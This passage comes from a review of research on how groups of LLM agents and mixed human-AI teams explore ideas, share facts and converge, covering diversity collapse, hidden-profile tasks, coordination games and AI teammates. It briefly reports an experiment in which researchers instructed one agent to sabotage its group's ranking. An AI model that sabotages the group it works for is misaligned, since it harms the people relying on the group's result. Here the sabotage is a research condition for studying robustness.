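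The narrow conversation scored 0.090. It started with small recycling hubs in apartment and office buildings, which soon became public workshops and then a citywide network. The agents then proposed a hackathon, an augmented-reality game, a televised game show and a world championship. The last idea was a global relay in which cities pass proposals to each other like an Olympic torch. The idea kept getting bigger and more theatrical, and further from anything that would remove plastic.

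In the excerpts, agents in both groups always chose to modify the current idea rather than replace it, but the groups differed in what they counted as a modification. The change from factories to floating gardens was labeled a modification even though it was a new idea, so the labels that agents give their own turns are a poor guide to whether they are exploring.

The protocol may also have contributed to the first group's breadth score. Seven of the 13 turns in the wide-ranging conversation were stock replies of agreement, compared with three of 11 in the narrow one. Even if all the proposals had shared a single vector, at right angles to that of the stock reply, global coherence would have been lower in the first conversation (0.71 compared with 0.78). The first conversation clearly did cover more ideas, but in the thousands of others that nobody read closely, a low score might partly reflect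 how often agents agreed.

### Speech and text

The humans spoke and the agents wrote, which is a serious problem for the contrast in smoothness between them. The human discussions that the researchers checked had about 125 utterances in 12 minutes or less. That is at least one every six seconds, which leaves room for perhaps 15 words in each. Whenever an agent in an instructed discussion modified something, it wrote out a complete idea and a reason for the change.

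Short utterances such as "yeah" or "go on" have little meaning of their own, so their embeddings may be far from those of the remarks around them. If Ana makes a proposal, Ben says "yeah" and Ana continues, the embeddings would appear to jump away and back, even though the conversation was flowing well. So low smoothness in human groups could reflect many short interjections, and high curvature could reflect a discussion that keeps returning to its subject after them. Poor recordings could also affect the results, because a team whose members talk over each other would have more transcription errors and appear less smooth, and it might also have worse ideas. The same formulas may therefore measure different things in human and agent groups.

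Time was also unequal. People had 12 minutes to understand the problem, discuss it and agree on an answer, while agents had 30 or 60 turns and could reread everything. The o3 agents could also reason at length before each turn. The results therefore can't show whether people would have come closer with an hour per problem, though someone deciding whether to use agents may reasonably count their speed as an advantage.

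### Repeats and newer models

GPT-4.1 and o3 both date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. The closest repeat of the comparison, *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses an older model. It compared pairs of GPT-4 agents with 102 pairs of people on three problems: improving cafeteria food, dealing with disruptive staff parties, and saving water. The human pairs typed to each other in a chatroom, which avoided transcription errors, and everyone had to write between 50 and 100 words, which prevented large differences in length.

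The agent pairs' ideas were more creative and more novel than the human pairs' on all three problems. In some agent pairs, one agent proposed ideas and the other criticised them until it gave an idea 10 out of 10. In the others, both agents proposed and criticised ideas. Having a separate critic made the ideas more useful on the water problem, but did not make them significantly more novel on any problem. A single agent's ideas were more creative than the human pairs' on two problems and about as creative on the third.

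This makes it less likely that speech recognition explains the gap between people and agents. But two of the researchers also worked on the larger study, and Luan and colleagues did not measure the paths of the conversations. As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the path comparison with newer models, so the evidence for a difference in smoothness comes from a single set of conversations.

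Research on single models suggests that newer ones may not clearly outperform the best people. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on a large collection of creative tasks. On five tasks that people had also done, the best person still scored higher than the best model. The human teams in the earlier comparison had no such lead, but they were not selected for high creativity, and the tasks were different.

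Newer models may also be less varied as a group. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave creative prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of prompts, it fell much less. A group that mixes today's models may therefore start with fewer different ideas than a similar group would have had in 2023.

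Agents may also look less original when they have to produce more than a short proposal. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Anthropic's Claude models, wrote and reviewed research studies. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that their research was rigorous but less novel than people's. In a much smaller experiment, however, *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that GPT-5 agents explored significantly more novel solutions to machine-learning problems than medal-winning people did.

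These findings don't necessarily contradict the result on plastic waste. An idea in that task needs only to differ from the other ideas in the study and sound workable in a hundred words, whereas a research study has to add to what scientists have already published, and its claims have to hold up in an experiment. The agents' advantage in novelty on short problems may therefore be a poor guide to how they would do on a long project.

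## Experiments on when agent groups spread out and when they settle

Hu and colleagues found that agent groups had somewhat better ideas when their conversations were broader. Results on other tasks are less consistent. When agents discuss a question, they often agree before they have considered enough alternatives or facts. When they have to coordinate without talking, they keep changing their answers after some of them should have stopped. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

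### Research proposals

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics in AI. Each group discussed a topic for several rounds, then turned the discussion into one proposal with a title, a hypothesis and a method. For each way of arranging the agents, 50 separate groups worked on every topic, producing 1,000 proposals. Most of the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024.

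The researchers mainly measured how much the proposals on a topic differed from one another, not how broad each group's conversation was. A group could discuss ten approaches and then choose the same one as the other 49 groups, which would leave little diversity among the proposals.

Their main measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different proposals a set effectively contains. It starts with a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ proposals. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

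$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

For two proposals with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The Vendi score is 2 if the proposals have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The bottle deposit and the compostable bottle, with a similarity of about 0.87, score 1.27. Ten equally common and unrelated topics would score 10 and fifty would score 50, so the score keeps rising as such topics are added, whereas the average distance levels off. When five experts judged which of two sets was more diverse, the score matched their judgement 87 per cent of the time.

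The roles that agents played had a large effect on how varied their proposals were. Leaderless groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08. Groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65, although one might expect their ideas to vary the most. Groups in which a senior expert led junior researchers also produced proposals that resembled one another. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise combined with hierarchy suppresses diversity.

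Two of their other results complicate this conclusion. Groups without roles converged about as tightly as groups with a leader, so agents don't need a leader to converge. When all the agents spoke as equals, senior personas led to more diverse proposals than junior ones. Perhaps the model has a usual answer for each topic, and some combinations of role and procedure move it further from that answer than others.

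The less diverse proposals scored slightly higher for quality. The experts from different fields averaged 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for the early-career groups. But the early-career groups' proposals scored highest for workability. DeepSeek-V3 gave these ratings itself, so they may be biased toward the conventional proposals it tends to write.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the diversity score only from about 3.1 to 3.3, in a set-up where scores were lower overall. The researchers describe this as a fall in diversity per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, but nearly all of that fall comes from dividing by a larger number of agents. It isn't clear why doubling the size of each group should double the number of distinct proposals that 50 groups produce.

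Chen and colleagues also varied what agents read and when. In the standard discussion, every agent read everything from the start. Proposals were more diverse at first when agents wrote their own ideas before reading anyone else's. When agents worked in subgroups, diversity recovered partway through, and the agents kept criticising each other's ideas in the later rounds. The arrangements ranked similarly with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, but its proposals stayed within a narrow range in every arrangement.

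The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment seemed to benefit from seeing each other's ideas, but they were told to propose something different. Reading other ideas may help an agent avoid them if it is told to, but may otherwise draw it towards them.

Within a single discussion, the agents' ideas became more spread out over the rounds, even as the group's general direction changed less and less. A group can therefore settle on a direction and still explore around it. The collapse occurs when many separate groups settle on the same direction. This may not matter to someone who needs one good proposal, but it is a problem for someone who runs 50 groups to get 50 different ideas.

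Some evidence suggests that agents also conform in longer conversations. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* had agents play Dungeons & Dragons, in which players make up a story together, and compared their games with human games that had the same characters and opening. The agents' games were less creative and more cohesive by text-based measures, and giving the agents personas did not make them behave more like people. The result is preliminary because the agents played only seven games.

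### Facts that only one agent has

Conformity does more obvious harm when agents hold different facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden profiles, which are tasks where the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option.

In one of them, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both places are ready to take people in, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. But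 an agent that knows only about the truck has little reason to think it matters.

Across the 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose it 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups. Models that did well alone did not always do well in groups, and several versions of GPT-5 did no better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

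People have the same difficulty, but less severely. On three of the tasks, human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4 per cent. Discussion therefore closed about 54 per cent of the gap. For GPT-4.1 it closed about 31 per cent, with accuracy rising from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when the model had all the facts.

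To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks.

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

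The agents used the facts well once they had them, so their main failure was not sharing them. Telling agents to share was less effective. GPT-4.1 groups told to share all their information reached only 47 per cent on the three tasks that people also did.

The exchange-then-decide protocol is the most useful result for designers. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and votes. The protocol doesn't tell agents that they hold different facts, but asking for objections to the leading option suits hidden profiles, where that option is usually wrong and the unshared facts are often the reasons why. The protocol might help less, or do harm, in ordinary decisions where the leading option is right.

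Larger groups did worse, with accuracy after discussion falling from 51 per cent with three agents to 2 per cent with seven. Each group size had its own tasks, and most sizes had only five, so the exact figures are uncertain. But we should expect some decline if the answer depends on every agent's facts. If each agent has a 70 per cent chance of mentioning its fact, the group hears all the facts 34 per cent of the time with three agents and 8 per cent with seven. *Consilience (2026)*, another study of hidden profiles, also warns that adding agents or rounds does not guarantee better reasoning.

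Dissent had mixed effects. On the three tasks, making one of four GPT-4.1 agents adversarial raised accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent, but the same change lowered accuracy from 89 to 31 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a critic to every group could therefore make some groups less accurate.

Telling agents who knows what may help more. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues gave agents a version of the student-president task in which each agent had hidden information about a different candidate. The groups' error was 66 per cent above the researchers' expert benchmark when no agent knew who had which information, and 17 per cent above it when every agent knew. The uncertainty was large, and the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are from 2024.

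Quick agreement does little harm when all the agents have the same information. In *Large Language Models for Collective Problem-Solving*, Du, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2024) had groups of GPT-4 agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a plane crash. The agents ranked the items better than 28 human groups did, after much shorter discussions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a short discussion can produce a good ranking.

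### Puzzles: more questions in more directions

Agents can also search widely and still miss the answer. *The Cost of Coordination* compared single ChatGPT-4o agents with pairs on situation puzzles, in which a host describes a strange event and the solver asks questions to find out what happened. In a well-known example, a man asks a barman for water, the barman points a gun at him, and the man thanks him and leaves. The man had hiccups, and the fright cured them. To work out that the barman was helping, a solver has to ask varied questions and put the answers together.

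Pairs asked about a broad range of topics, and their questions were as good as those of single agents, but they solved the puzzles significantly less accurately. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed 47 per cent of the shortfall to the time agents spent talking to each other, which left fewer questions for the host. The other 53 per cent remained after accounting for the number and quality of questions. The researchers think the pairs had trouble combining what they had learned.

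That explanation is plausible, but the model did not test it directly. The 53 per cent covers everything that the number and quality of questions couldn't explain. For example, two agents may each have followed their own theory and collected too few answers to settle it.

Doubling the time limit didn't help the pairs catch up with the single agents. Both asked about twice as many questions, and the ratio between their results stayed the same. The experiment had a sample of only 82, about 20 for each combination of group and time limit, and used ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. Still, the result is a useful contrast to the research proposals, because here the agents explored widely but failed at the next step.

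### Guessing a number together

The clearest case of agents failing to settle comes from Group Binary Search, a game in which each player picks a number and the picks must add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see each other's picks. After each round, they all learn either whether the sum was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. They keep picking until they hit the target or have played 15 rounds.

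Suppose the target is 60 and Ana, Ben and Chloe each pick 10. The sum is 30, so they learn they are 30 too low. If each adds 30, the new sum is 120, which is 60 too high, so the error has doubled. They would reach the target if each added 10, or if Ana added 30 while Ben and Chloe kept their picks. The second way is simpler in a large group because it doesn't require everyone to judge their share of the correction, but it does require most players to keep their picks.

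*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of agents with 18 human groups from an earlier experiment. The agent groups had the same sizes and targets as the human groups, and each group played ten games in a row. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025. The table gives the average number of rounds a group needed, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The two single models in the table were told to reason before picking.

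| Players | Exact error, 2–3 players | Exact error, 4–7 | Exact error, 10–17 | High or low, 2–3 | High or low, 4–7 | High or low, 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| Mixed models | 13.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 14.1 |

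One model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, was about as fast as people overall, and faster in small groups that learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Knowing the exact error helped people at every group size but often slowed the agents. People also improved with practice, by about 0.6 rounds per game with exact feedback and 0.9 without it. The agents hardly improved, even though they had the results of all their earlier games.

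People and agents also corrected errors differently. When a human group learned that its sum was 100 too high, it lowered the sum by about 77 on average. Agent groups lowered theirs by about 139, overshooting the target. If groups always react this way, an error of 100 shrinks to 23 and then about 5 for people, while for agents it becomes −39 and then about 15. Overshooting by this much should slow a group down but not prevent it from reaching the target, so it doesn't fully explain why some models never solved a game in large groups.

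Constant switching is probably another part of the explanation. In human groups, fewer players changed their number as the group came closer to the target. Some players (4 per cent in small groups, 12 per cent in medium ones and 19 per cent in large ones) never changed it during a whole game. No agent kept the same number for a whole game. Agent groups often started with nearly every member switching and kept switching near the target, so the sum kept moving when it needed only a small correction.

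In the human comparison, staying put and success went together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Maini and colleagues provide better evidence by retraining a small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They rewarded it for keeping its number and giving a sensible reason, and saved several versions during training. The original model almost never kept its number, while the last version almost always did. Versions in between often solved the most games and needed the fewest rounds, which makes sense because a group overshoots when everyone moves and stops searching when nobody does. Each result comes from only 15 games, so it is uncertain how often agents should keep their number.

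Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 agents play the game, telling them only whether the sum was too high or too low. In 7,150 runs with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so the odds with 15 agents were a little over a third of those with three. More randomness in the agents' answers raised the odds. Agents that think alike make the same correction at the same time, and randomness partly disrupts this.

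Riedl then tried to make groups of ten agents take on different roles. Agents in some groups received personas, and agents in others also received an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Both changes led to more stable differences between agents, especially the second. But with 200 groups in each condition, overall success did not differ significantly from that of groups with neither change. Distinct roles are apparently not enough if the agents' contributions don't add up to the right total.

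### Questions with a correct answer

Free discussion often fails to make good use of an agent that knows the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, groups of eight fell further short of their expert than groups of two or four. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage its group with the worst possible ranking, the group's result hardly suffered, presumably because the agents' habit of compromising diluted the saboteur's influence as it did the expert's.

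Some of the same researchers later found that agents did better when they had learned how to organise a discussion. For *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built a team from three models released by mid-2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They avoided stronger models because those already solve most of the test problems.

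The team learned from 15 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. At first, the agents solved a problem separately, discussed it for two rounds and voted. One agent, o3-mini, then read the transcripts, worked out what had gone wrong and proposed changes to the roles and stages of the discussion. The team tried each change on the original problem and, if it worked, on five others. The researchers kept ten strategies and made no further changes to them.

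Several of these strategies deliberately delay agreement. In one, each agent proposes a method that differs from those already proposed, the agents divide the methods among themselves, and they compare results only afterwards. In another, an agent challenges any step where the group might be suppressing a correct minority view. In a third, the group relies on DeepSeek-V3 for unusual solutions, but the other two agents check them without its help.

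On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies, and each produces an answer with a short explanation. One agent then reads the explanations and chooses an answer. The experiments tested the team on five sets of mathematics and physics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest single member | 48.8% |
| Three-round debate | 52.7% |
| Team of three o3-mini copies using the same strategies | 56.0% |
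| One model playing all the roles, with about equal computing | 58.7% |
| Mixed team with learned strategies | 66.7% |

The mixed team scored 17.9 percentage points higher than its strongest member, but the gain fell to 8 points when a single model got about the same amount of computing. The 8-point gain is better evidence that the team worked well together, though it varied between tests. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2026, the team and the single model with equal computing both scored 39.4 per cent.

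Pappu and colleagues emphasise that the team also beat 59.0 per cent, the score it would have got by always choosing the right answer when at least one member had found it alone. The team must therefore have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. In one of their examples from the same tournament, all three agents first answered wrongly. One then supplied the main idea, DeepSeek-V3 corrected a counting error and Claude checked the result.

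This example is convincing, but the comparison makes the discussions look more useful than they were. Each member had one attempt alone, while the team worked through the problem ten times. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on one attempt has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. The team may therefore have found some of the answers that no member had found alone simply by trying again.

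The researchers trained another team on difficult science questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1. It averaged 72.8 per cent on three tests of knowledge and logic, barely more than the 72.1 per cent scored by a single model using about the same amount of computing. At least one of the team's answers was right on 87.9 per cent of the questions, so the team had explored enough to find many more correct answers than it chose.

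Whether a team benefits from discussion may therefore depend on how easily it can recognise a correct solution. To measure this, the researchers showed ten other models a right and a wrong solution from the team and counted how often they chose the right one. They ranked the eight tests by this score and by how much the team had improved on its strongest member. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, which stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one test.

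This fits the research on people, who benefit more from working in a group when everyone recognises the right answer on hearing it. However, the eight tests come from two teams with different members and strategies, and those differences may explain some of the pattern. A stronger test would keep the problems the same, make correct solutions easier to recognise, and measure whether the team improves.

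### Why agents agree too soon in one task and keep switching in another

Agents that share their training could fail in both ways because they are too similar. Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, so they soon agree in a discussion. They also tend to make the same correction in the guessing game, where the group needs them to act differently.

Mixing different models can make a group's answers less similar, but the group still needs a way to use those differences. Mixing helped with mathematics, where the mixed team scored 10.7 points more than three copies of o3-mini. Part of that difference may be due to the team's strategies, since it had developed some of them around DeepSeek-V3's particular habits. In the guessing game, groups of mixed models behaved more differently from one another but were no better at reaching the target. In the research-proposal study, the effects of different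 discussion arrangements also appeared in groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

The tasks also give agents different feedback. In the guessing game, agents learn after every round before the last that the group is wrong, which gives each of them a reason to change its number. In a hidden profile, no one tells the agents that they are wrong, and they hear mostly from others who favour the same option, which gives them a reason to agree. An agent that reacts strongly to the latest message would therefore switch too much in the game and agree too soon in a discussion.

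This would explain both results without assuming that agents generally prefer exploration or exploitation. It would also explain why knowing the exact error helped agents so little, since they would react more strongly to a larger reported error. But it is still a hypothesis, and it fits the puzzles less well, because there the host's answers kept giving agents information and the pairs seem to have had trouble combining it.

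The evidence that the protocol matters is stronger, because researchers changed the protocol while keeping the model the same. When GPT-4.1 agents exchanged facts and objections before deciding, their accuracy on hidden profiles rose from 4 to 80 per cent. In the guessing game, Maini and colleagues told agents to develop consistent roles and adjust their reactions to the group, but this did not reliably help. A protocol can require an agent to state a fact, but an agent advised to keep its number the same must still decide when to do so. A rule that let only one or two agents change their numbers in each round might work better.

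Another possibility is that agents don't find out enough about each other. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that agents often interact in short-sighted and polarised ways, which makes them coordinate badly. In a hidden profile, such agents would not ask what the others know. In the guessing game, they would not work out how the others are likely to react. But Riedl's agents were told to think about how others might react, and this changed their roles without significantly raising their success.

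Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by swapping the conditions of the two tasks. They could tell agents whether the group was right after each vote on a hidden profile, and let agents talk between rounds of the guessing game. If agents mainly follow the latest message, the first change should make them switch between options and the second should help them settle. If they fail mainly because they are too similar, giving them different models and a protocol that uses the differences should make more difference than either change.

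## Groups that mix people and AI

An AI that joins a human group adds its own suggestions and also changes what people see and whom they respond to. If its suggestions are all alike, it may draw people towards them, much as AI agents draw each other towards similar ideas in diversity collapse. It may also give people a starting point they lacked, or prompt a quiet member to share a fact.

### Bots that pass on people's guesses

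A bot can affect how a group searches just by passing on what people have already said. Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) tested such bots in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*. In their game, 125 groups of 15 people looked for a hidden target among 20,000 nouns. A noun scored more points the closer its embedding was to the target's, so if the target was "dog", "cat" would score well. In each of 25 rounds, players typed a noun, learned its score and saw the latest nouns and scores of their network neighbours. Every group also played one game in which nobody saw anyone else's guesses.

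Connected players' guesses were closer to the target on average than isolated players' guesses, but the best guess in a game was about equally good whether or not players were connected. Connected players also explored more, whereas contact reduced exploration in several of the earlier experiments. The researchers think this is because players had to come up with every noun themselves, and a neighbour's noun gave them somewhere to start. Their explanation fits the account of brainstorming as a search through memory, especially as nobody in this game had to wait for a turn.

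In three other games, two bots joined the network. Each bot picked one of its neighbours' latest nouns, and the other bot then showed that noun to its own neighbours elsewhere in the network. Depending on the game, the bots picked the noun most similar to the others, the least similar, or one at random. If the neighbours had guessed "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk", a bot picking the most similar noun would choose "cat", whose average similarity to the other three is 0.48, and a bot picking the least similar would choose "desk", whose average is 0.11. Nobody told the players which neighbours were bots.

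The main results measure how close guesses came to the target, not how much of the search space they covered. They therefore don't settle whether the least-similar bot widens the search and the most-similar bot narrows it, as one might expect. No bot improved the guesses across all the problems. On the easier problems, the most-similar bot improved the average guess but not the best one.

The researchers made some problems harder by giving extra points to nouns near a decoy, which created a second, lower peak in the scores. When the decoy raised the scores of 12,000 nouns, points were a poor guide to where to look, and the most-similar bot no longer helped. When the decoy affected fewer nouns, the bot still helped somewhat. A noun that resembles several other guesses probably comes from an area where several players have had some success, so passing it on filters out stray guesses.

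The least-similar bot relayed the unusual guesses. On one decoy problem, players' guesses were closer to the decoy with this bot than with the most-similar one, so unusual suggestions didn't protect the group from the decoy. The researchers tested many combinations of bot and problem, and several of the effects were only just significant, so some may be due to chance.

The players didn't talk, so the game can't show whether bots affect how smoothly a conversation flows, but Ueshima and colleagues compared each player's consecutive nouns. After a high score, connected players tended to choose another noun close by more often than isolated players did. Contact with other people seems to have given players more areas to try and helped them judge when to stay in one.

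### People and a language model taking turns

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used a similar game but added a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that made its own guesses. Each game had ten rounds. In each round, one player made ten guesses, and the next player saw the best guess so far. The researchers compared four kinds of game, planning 50 of each, and did not tell people that some guesses might come from an AI. The highest possible score was about 202.

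| Who played the ten rounds | Average best score in a game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI, about half the rounds each | 120 | 102–137 |
| One person throughout | 114 | 97–131 |
| A different person each round | 113 | 96–130 |
| AI only | 95 | 79–111 |

The mixed games had the highest average, but the intervals overlap so much that their lead over the all-human games could easily be chance. When the researchers averaged the best scores from every round, however, mixed games did significantly better than each of the other three kinds. As with the bots, adding an AI improved the average across rounds more clearly than it improved the best answer.

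The AI's guesses were the least varied. When the target was "compass", for example, AI-only games tended to stay on subjects such as musical instruments. Guesses in mixed games were about as varied as in games where different people took turns, so the AI did not noticeably reduce breadth. Smoothness doesn't apply because players passed on a single word and never replied to each other.

People who played all ten rounds alone made the most varied guesses, which seems to contradict the finding that isolated players explored less. The two studies measured variety differently, but the results may also differ because of what players saw. Players in the bot experiment saw several neighbours' latest nouns, good and bad, which gave them several places to start, while players in this experiment saw only the best guess, which gave them a reason to stay near it.

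People seem to have helped the AI more than it helped them. The AI scored significantly higher in mixed games than in AI-only games, while people's gain over all-human games was small enough to be due to chance. A person's guess can move an AI to a new area, while another AI's best guess may keep it in the same one. Mixing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 brought only marginal gains, so adding a second model helped less than adding people. However, the AI was given only the same request for a one-word guess that people received, and a better prompt might have made it search more widely in AI-only games. In the map experiment by He, Kuhlman and Deng, adding one sentence to the prompt changed how agents searched.

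Li and colleagues also report that both people and AI used a larger share of unique words in mixed games. This may be partly because each kind of player made only about half as many guesses in those games, and a shorter list tends to contain a smaller share of repeats.

They also found that all-human and mixed groups made more varied guesses for difficult words than for easy ones, while AI-only groups did not. The researchers take this as a sign that groups that included people moved from exploration to exploitation as they made progress. However, guesses close to a target are also close to each other, so success reduces variety even if nobody changes strategy.

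An AI partner may narrow the search more when people produce many ideas with it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a Penn State study of brainstorming and creative writing that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI. People with an AI produced more, but the human pairs had more diverse ideas, and the benefit of a human partner grew as the work went on. In the word game, an AI could influence the next player through only one word, which may be why it reduced variety so little.

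AI also appears to help less when it joins a team than when it stands in for a missing colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals with AI did as well on product-development problems as teams without it. But *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment found no significant difference between teams with and without AI.

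### An AI teammate that talks

An AI in a conversation also takes up turns and attention. If Ana suggests waiting for a storm to pass and an AI then restates all the options, Ben may respond to the AI, leaving Ana's suggestion undiscussed.

Nia Nixon and her colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, looked for this effect in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). Student teams had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers to a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) playing a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr".

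SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI was the most active member of all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages. Students in AI teams also picked up less on what their teammates had said, averaging 0.065 on a measure of this called responsivity, compared with 0.098 in all-human teams. Their teammates also picked up less on what these students said.

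Responsivity is similar to smoothness, but it is measured for each person rather than for a conversation. By this measure, the AI made the exchange between people less smooth. Its effect on breadth is less certain, but the AI is unlikely to have made the conversations much broader. The students' own messages contained about as much new information as those in all-human teams, but each student participated less and the AI added little that was new.

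The effect was present from the start and did not grow. Students in AI teams also felt that influence was less equally shared, and the more the AI dominated, the less valued they felt (a correlation of −0.52). That correlation comes from only 16 teams, and causation could also run in the other direction, since an AI will dominate any conversation in which the students have little to say.

Another problem is that the AI teams had one fewer person, which could itself change how people respond to each other. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, gives some idea of how much this matters. It also compared teams of three students with teams of two students and an AI, GPT-4. The teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival. GPT-4's messages again contained less new information than its human teammates' (0.45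 compared with 0.58). But students' responsivity was no lower with the AI (0.092) than without it (0.080), and the difference could be due to chance.

Having only two people in a team therefore doesn't always reduce responsivity, so group size is a less likely explanation for the later result. An AI teammate doesn't always make people respond less to each other, either. The two experiments used different models and different tasks, and either the model or the task could account for the difference in results.

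Neither result shows that the teams made worse decisions. Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the study of the stranded climber had no strong measure of decision quality. Team members might exchange less with each other and still reach a better decision because the AI had said something useful.

A quieter AI may have different effects, and they may take weeks to appear. In *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 student teams worked with an AI in weekly sessions. The software limited the AI to about 30 per cent of the turns, which is close to an equal share in a team of three students and an AI. In nine teams, the AI questioned quick agreement and raised perspectives that nobody had considered. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had overlooked, but offered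 no solutions.

In every session, students gave the supportive AI lower ratings for helpfulness than the challenging AI. Students with the supportive AI also began by rating their teams lower on combining ideas, building on them and dealing with disagreement, but by the end they rated their teams higher than students with the challenging AI did. These ratings suggest that people's remarks became better connected, but they are only impressions. The experiment had no teams without an AI for comparison, and it did not test whether the supportive AI led to better work.

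The teams that found the supportive AI least helpful improved the most, so good support from the AI may not explain the improvement. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader", and Nixon and colleagues suggest that these teams may have grown closer by coping with it together.

### An AI that runs the discussion

An AI facilitator tries to improve how people reach an answer but leaves the answer to them. Córdova and colleagues tested one on a hidden-profile task. Groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job by text chat. Each person knew six facts about every candidate, four that the others also knew and two that the others did not. The right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's own facts favoured a different candidate.

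The facilitator ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked as follows:

1. After each new message, the model scored three possible actions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging someone who had said little, and arguing for an alternative to the emerging favourite.
2. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that kind. Otherwise it stayed silent.
3. If someone had written in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

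The model could read the chat but couldn't see the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't simply steer the group to the right answer. It wrote to everyone in 46 groups and to each member privately in another 46, and the remaining 46 had no facilitator.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members chose the right candidate | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Private facts shared about the right candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

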